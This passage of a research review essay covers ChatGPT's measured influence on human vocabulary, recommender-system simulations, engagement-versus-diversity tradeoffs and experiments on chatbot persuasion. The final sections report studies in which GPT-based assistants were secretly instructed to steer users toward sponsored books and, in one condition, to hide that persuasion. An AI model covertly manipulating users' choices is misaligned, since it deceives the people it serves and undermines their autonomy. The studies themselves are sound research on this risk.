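Some of the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. The synthetic control accounts for a steady rise, because the comparison words have to follow the same path for six years, but it cannot rule out that a word's use accelerated in late 2022 for some other reason. To test this, Yakura and colleagues moved the assumed release date to each of 28 earlier months, and never found as strong a change across the 36 top words (p = 0.034). They also searched for the biggest changes regardless of GPT score. "Pandemic"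 and "vaccine" fell as COVID-19 left the news, while "gpu" and "python" rose with interest in machine learning. Unlike these words, "boast" and "meticulous" are not tied to an obvious subject that could explain the change in their use.

The researchers consider their weakest assumption to be that ChatGPT did not affect how often people used the comparison words. The estimates are too low if it also made words like "convey" or "prominent" slightly more common, and too high if it made them rarer. Choosing comparison words with GPT scores near zero reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

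If a podcaster picks up "delve" from a colleague who got it from ChatGPT, the method counts this as ChatGPT's effect. That is correct for measuring how the release changed spoken English, but the podcasts cannot show how many speakers learned the word directly from a machine. According to Fortune (2025), the linguist Emily Bender believes that even people who avoid AI can end up repeating its phrases, because there is so much synthetic text online and in email. Yakura and colleagues simulated such indirect spread among 2,000 speakers, and one source with many listeners shifted the whole population. Because the simulation assumed that speakers copy their neighbours, it shows how words could spread this way but does not measure how often they do.

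The 2026 experiment tested whether people pick up words directly from a chatbot. In April, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to use only one word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup", chosen at random for each participant. After twelve rounds and three minutes of puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud for somebody else and still favoured the chatbot's words. When they later had to choose between the two synonyms, they picked the chatbot's word 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected without any influence.

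Random assignment rules out the possibility that the chatbot was merely following a trend in human speech. The experiment also shows that people can pick up a machine's wording without a reward, whereas the players who copied machines did so for points. But "mug" is an ordinary word that everyone already knew, and the test took place in one sitting. The effect was about as large as earlier studies had found between two human speakers, so a chatbot may be no more persuasive in conversation than a person, though it has far more conversations.

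### Evidence from other research groups

In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) also used unscripted podcasts. They took equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022 from each of 17 science and technology shows, 22.1 million words in all, and tracked 20 words that LLMs overuse. Fourteen became more common, five of them significantly, and six became less common, two of them significantly. As a group, the 20 words became significantly more common, while 87 synonyms showed no overall change.

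"Delve" rose by 47 percent, from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words. At 150 words a minute, that is one extra "delve" in about 80 hours of conversation. The percentage increase was almost the same as in the center's science and technology podcasts, but it was not statistically significant, because the recordings contain only about 30 uses before 2022 and 50 after.

The results agree less well for other words. "Realm" fell by 18 percent, although it had risen in the center's 2024 analysis of academic talks. "Crucial" fell by 25 percent, while the center's 2026 version lists it among the words with the clearest changes in trend. The results depend heavily on the choice of measure, but they need not conflict, since a slowing decline also counts as an upward change in trend.

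Anderson and colleagues have no equivalent of the synthetic control, and they leave open what caused the increases. "Align", one of the five words whose use rose significantly, may have become more common because of discussions of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human values. Another problem is that Lex Fridman's podcast supplied about a fifth of the words before 2022 and nearly a third afterwards, because its episodes got longer. The speech habits of one host and his guests therefore count for more in the later period.

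Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, compared writing and speech in the machine learning community, using more than 30,000 conference abstracts and 1,000 talks. They tracked eight words, including "significant", "crucial" and "comprehensive". These words became more common in both, but the increase was smaller in the talks. In their 2024 preprint, Geng and colleagues concede that speakers may have used an LLM to prepare their talks or slides, so the results only weakly support the podcast findings.

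Word use can differ greatly between writing and speech. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) examined articles in journals published by MDPI and found "underscore" or a related form in 0.8 percent of those from 2021 and 22.8 percent of those from 2025. Anderson and colleagues did not find the verb "underscore" in the podcasts they studied. Editing software therefore probably caused most of the word's rise in print, and this effect of software made the original evidence from papers hard to interpret.

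### Feedback loop, permanence and diversity

Yakura and colleagues asked in 2024 whether a loop between human and machine culture was closing, and in 2026 they described the two as a single integrated system. It is uncontroversial that models learn from human text, and the podcasts and the experiment give good evidence that models also influence human speech. For the loop to close, the changed speech would also have to affect later models, and none of these studies tests that.

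The history of "delve" looks more like correction than amplification. ChatGPT's preference for the word weakened from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, while podcasters were saying it more, and the preference had disappeared by GPT-5. Yakura and colleagues interpret this as OpenAI's reaction to the word's notoriety. If so, humans were selecting how machines behave, which is one of the routes described in the 2023 Perspective. Yakura and colleagues also argue that human language can no longer serve as an independent safeguard against model collapse, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a modest change in a few dozen words.

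The same history counts against calling the change irreversible. Geng and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the indirect influence of LLMs "seems unstoppable", but the use of "delve" in speech returned to its earlier level within about two years. However, "delve" was famous, and people may abandon a word faster once others laugh at it. Most of the affected words have lasted longer in scientific writing. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) followed 14,484 words and found that 796 surged after 2022, while only 71 rose and then dropped. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) reports that "significant" kept rising in academic papers, and suggests that authors now choose among a model's outputs or revise them. It is unknown whether the less conspicuous words will stay in speech.

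The claim about lost diversity has the least support. A speaker who adds "delve" to "explore" and "examine" has a larger vocabulary. Diversity would shrink if the favoured words replaced others, but Yakura and colleagues found no matching decline in the words that ChatGPT avoids. There is some displacement in the text of papers, where 199 words declined, including plain ones such as "good" and "happen".

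*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* calls the affected words a negligible part of a vocabulary of tens of millions. This is too reassuring, because most words in that vocabulary must be extremely rare, and a few common words can change how a whole literature reads. "Enhance" alone appeared in 65 percent of the MDPI articles in 2025. The studies of speech counted words, but to find out whether people are starting to sound alike, researchers would have to measure how much speakers differ from one another.

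## Algorithms that choose what people see and copy

In the 2026 points game, participants saw five scores and chose whom to copy. Online, a recommender system usually makes part of that choice by selecting or ranking the items and people a user sees.

In the 2023 Perspective, Brinkmann and colleagues describe two common ways of choosing which items to show users. Content filtering compares an item's attributes with a user's history, so someone who has bought running shoes sees other running gear of similar price and design. Collaborative filtering looks for users with similar histories. If users A and B have enjoyed many of the same films and albums, and B also liked a certain book, the system may recommend that book to A, who in effect learns from B without knowing that B exists. This can happen even if the book has nothing in common with the films except its audience.

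Other systems recommend people to follow. These suggestions can matter for longer than a suggested book because they change where a user's later information comes from. Brinkmann and colleagues cite evidence that the "Who to follow" feature on Twitter (now X) disproportionately benefited the accounts that were already most popular, which were not necessarily the best ones to learn from.

It is hard to measure how much of this influence comes from the software, because recommender systems respond to what people click, and people who make content respond to what the systems promote. Researchers have therefore turned to simulations, where they can change the algorithm and hold everything else constant.

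### A simulated society with a perfect recommender

*Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* (Czaplicka, Baumann and Rahwan, 2025) simulates a population that learns partly from neighbours and partly from an algorithm. It studies cumulative culture, in which each generation builds on what earlier ones left. All three researchers also worked on the Perspective.

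The standard simulation has 100 agents in a random network, with an average of *k* neighbours each. Agents start with no traits and 1,000 units of effort. Every trait belongs to one of 100 branches and has a level, and an agent needs a level 5 trait before it can acquire a level 6 trait. Cultural complexity is the highest level each agent reaches, averaged over the population.

Each trait also has a payoff that does not depend on its level. About half of all possible traits are worth nothing and a few are worth around 50 points, so a society can become more complex without becoming much better off.

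At each step, an agent goes through the following stages:

1. With a probability of 1 in 100, a newcomer with no traits replaces the agent.
2. With probability *r*, the agent turns to the algorithm. The algorithm has a complete list of the traits invented so far and returns the one with the highest payoff at the agent's next level. This costs 1 unit.
3. Otherwise, the agent picks the neighbour with the highest total payoff and copies that neighbour's trait at the next level, for 5 units. This fails if the neighbour is no further ahead.
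4. An agent that has learned nothing tries to invent a trait at the next level in a random branch. The attempt costs 10 units even if the trait turns out to be worthless.

However many neighbours the agents had, complexity rose steadily with *r*, while the average payoff peaked somewhere between pure social learning (*r* = 0) and pure recommendation (*r* = 1). The payoff was highest when agents had one neighbour on average and used the algorithm about 70 percent of the time. Agents with more neighbours gained less from the algorithm.

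Agents invent only when they fail to learn. If *r* is 1, this happens mainly when nobody has reached the next level. Suppose the first agent to reach level 6 finds a trait worth 2 points. Later agents all learn that trait for 1 unit of effort, and hardly anyone discovers that another branch has one worth 50. In a sparse network without the algorithm, many agents have no neighbour ahead of them, so they keep inventing alternatives at levels that others have already passed, but good inventions spread slowly. A mixture works better because failed copying supplies the alternatives and the algorithm spreads the best of them.

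A variant of the model supports this explanation. When agents copied a random neighbour instead of the most successful one, payoffs were much lower without the algorithm but higher when recommendations were frequent. Random copying fails more often, which leads to more inventions. In this model the algorithm can pick out the high scorers for the agents, whereas people in the sorting experiment had to do it themselves.

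Czaplicka and colleagues found the same pattern with other population sizes and network shapes. Changing the costs moved the peak but did not remove it. A later simulation, *Modest Algorithmic Mediation can Maximize Topical Diversity in Hybrid Human-AI Systems* (2026), also found an intermediate optimum, but for the diversity of topics that users see. Diversity peaked when the strength of algorithmic ranking was only about 0.10 to 0.25, and this optimum rose when users shared more. The two scales measure different things, so neither gives a recommended level for real platforms.

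The most important assumption is that the algorithm has access to the true payoff of every trait and always recommends the best one for the user. Czaplicka and colleagues call this idealised and leave biased algorithms to future work. Their results come from a simulated society, and they want researchers to test these predictions on people.

### When the aim is engagement

Commercial platforms usually rank content by engagement, meaning how likely users are to click, watch or share. In *Algorithm-mediated social learning in online social networks* (2023), Brady, Lindstrom and colleagues argue that such algorithms exploit biases in human learning. People pay special attention to "PRIME" information, which is prestigious, in-group, moral or emotional. This attention normally helps them learn from successful people, follow their group's norms and notice who breaks the rules.

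Algorithms designed to increase engagement promote PRIME information because it attracts attention, and the signals then become less reliable. *Social media algorithms warp how people learn from each other, research shows*, in The Conversation, points out that people can fake prestige online. Users who often see extreme views with many likes may also think those views are more common than they are, according to Kellogg Insight's *Socialized by Social Media*. Brady and colleagues use the term "functional misalignment" for the mismatch between the algorithm's goal of engagement and the cooperation and problem-solving that social learning serves.

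This account and the simulation differ mainly in what the algorithm optimises. If the simulated algorithm sorted traits by expected clicks instead of payoff, it would spread whatever attracted the most attention, useful or not. Their predictions would be similar for a repair video that people watch because it works, but very different for a false rumour that makes them angry.

Brady later led a field experiment that measured some of these effects. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned 2,000 American users of the social network Bluesky to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. An engagement-based feed contained roughly 37 percent more moral outrage and political content before the election than a feed that showed the newest posts first,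 and nearly 80 percent more afterwards. Users of the engagement-based feed saw their network as more hostile to the other party and underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts.

However, the feed did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared. The experiment supports the claims about amplification and misperception, but it found no sign that users adopted the behaviour they saw more of, though two months may have been too short for them to do so.

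A third feed reduced the influence of extreme and very frequent posters. Its users saw less toxic content than users of the engagement-based feed, and after the election they enjoyed Bluesky more. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets that its engagement-based algorithm chose for them. Ranking by users' stated preferences reduced angry and partisan content but may have strengthened echo chambers, in which people mostly see opinions like their own.

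### How much engagement does diversity cost?

Platforms are more likely to accept diverse feeds if doing so loses them little engagement. In *Optimal Engagement-Diversity Tradeoffs in Social Media*, Baumann, Halpern and colleagues (2024) calculated how much engagement platforms would have to give up. In their mathematical model, tweets come in *T* types, and each user has a fixed probability of retweeting each type. At every step, the platform can add up to one tweet to each user's feed, and the rest of the feed comes from the accounts the user follows.

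Engagement is the expected number of retweets per step once the system has settled down. Diversity is the smallest expected number of tweets of any type that any user sees. A feed has δ-diversity if this number is at least δ, so with δ = 0.05 every user sees each type at least once in 20 steps on average. The cost of δ-diversity is the share of the highest possible engagement that the platform loses by guaranteeing it. For δ up to 1/*T*, Baumann and colleagues proved that

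cost ≤ the smaller of *T*δ(1 − α/β) and (*T* − 1)δ

Here every user's average retweet probability across the types is at least α, and no retweet probability is higher than β. In an invented example with four types, δ = 0.05, α = 0.06 and β = 0.10, the loss is at most 4 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.08, or 8 percent of engagement. If all users were equally keen on every type, α could equal β and diversity would not reduce engagement. If each user cared about only one type, the loss could reach 15 percent. The loss can equal the bound even in a network where nobody follows anybody, so the spread of retweets never increases the worst-case loss.

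Baumann and colleagues then estimated retweet probabilities from Twitter data collected in 2016. In a network of 7,284 users who tweeted about abortion, giving up 5 percent of engagement allowed a diversity of about 0.03, and giving up 10 percent allowed about 0.07. The estimated 10 percent loss is much lower than the worst-case bound of 21 percent for a diversity of 0.07. But 0.07 is still modest, since a platform that showed all four types equally would guarantee 0.25. These figures are also calculations, and no user received a different feed.

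The way the researchers defined the types is a weakness. They grouped hashtags that often appeared in the same tweets, which put "prolife" and "prochoice" into one type. A feed could therefore meet the diversity requirement without ever showing a user the other side of the abortion debate. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that it is unsettled whether more diverse feeds reduce polarisation.

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz and colleagues, 2020) reports a field experiment on Spotify that compared personalised podcast recommendations with recommendations based on demographics. Personalisation increased engagement but reduced the diversity of the podcasts people played. It also seemed to affect what they streamed from parts of the app outside the experiment, which suggests that recommendations can influence what people choose on their own.

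### From ranking to persuasion

The Perspective anticipated that LLMs would add a new form of selection, in which a machine argues for an option instead of just ranking it higher. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) tested whether such persuasion works. Three of the five authors, including Rahwan, are from the center.

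The 528 British participants had to choose between two novels by Haruki Murakami, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*. They first spent up to ten minutes talking to a shopping assistant built on GPT-4. The researchers had secretly told it to promote one of the books, which they picked at random for each participant, and to do so subtly and without lying. In one conversation, the assistant acknowledged that *Kafka on the Shore* better suited the participant's taste for fantasy, but it praised the participant's openness to other genres and recommended *Norwegian Wood*.

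Werner and colleagues estimate that about 36 percent of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had promoted the other book. The study had no neutral assistant, so the estimate comes from comparing the two groups. If a neutral assistant would have produced a result halfway between the two, each version changed the choices of about 18 percent of participants. The choice was also hypothetical, so participants had little reason to resist.

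Despite the paper's title, 61 percent of participants said, when asked afterwards, that the assistant had tried to influence them. Ordinary shoppers might notice less, because the instructions told participants that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, and a correct answer could earn them £2. The steering had a significant effect even on participants who detected it.

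The experiment had no group that used a ranked list, so it could not show whether persuasion works better than ranking. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) made that comparison with 2,012 American e-book readers and five newer LLMs. Participants chose from a catalogue of 5,495 books, and the researchers randomly designated a fifth of them as sponsored.

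| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were promoted, averaged across participants. Participants who noticed nothing scored zero. This measure is stricter than the one Werner and colleagues used.

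Placing books first had little effect on people's choices, even in a chat, but persuasion in conversation had a large effect, which the labels did not significantly reduce. The experiment covered only cheap books and a single session, and it does not show how often companies instruct their chatbots to persuade people in this way.

The chatbots rarely made false claims. The techniques most strongly associated with success were adding caveats about the other books and describing them without enthusiasm. A rule against lying would therefore leave much of this influence in place.
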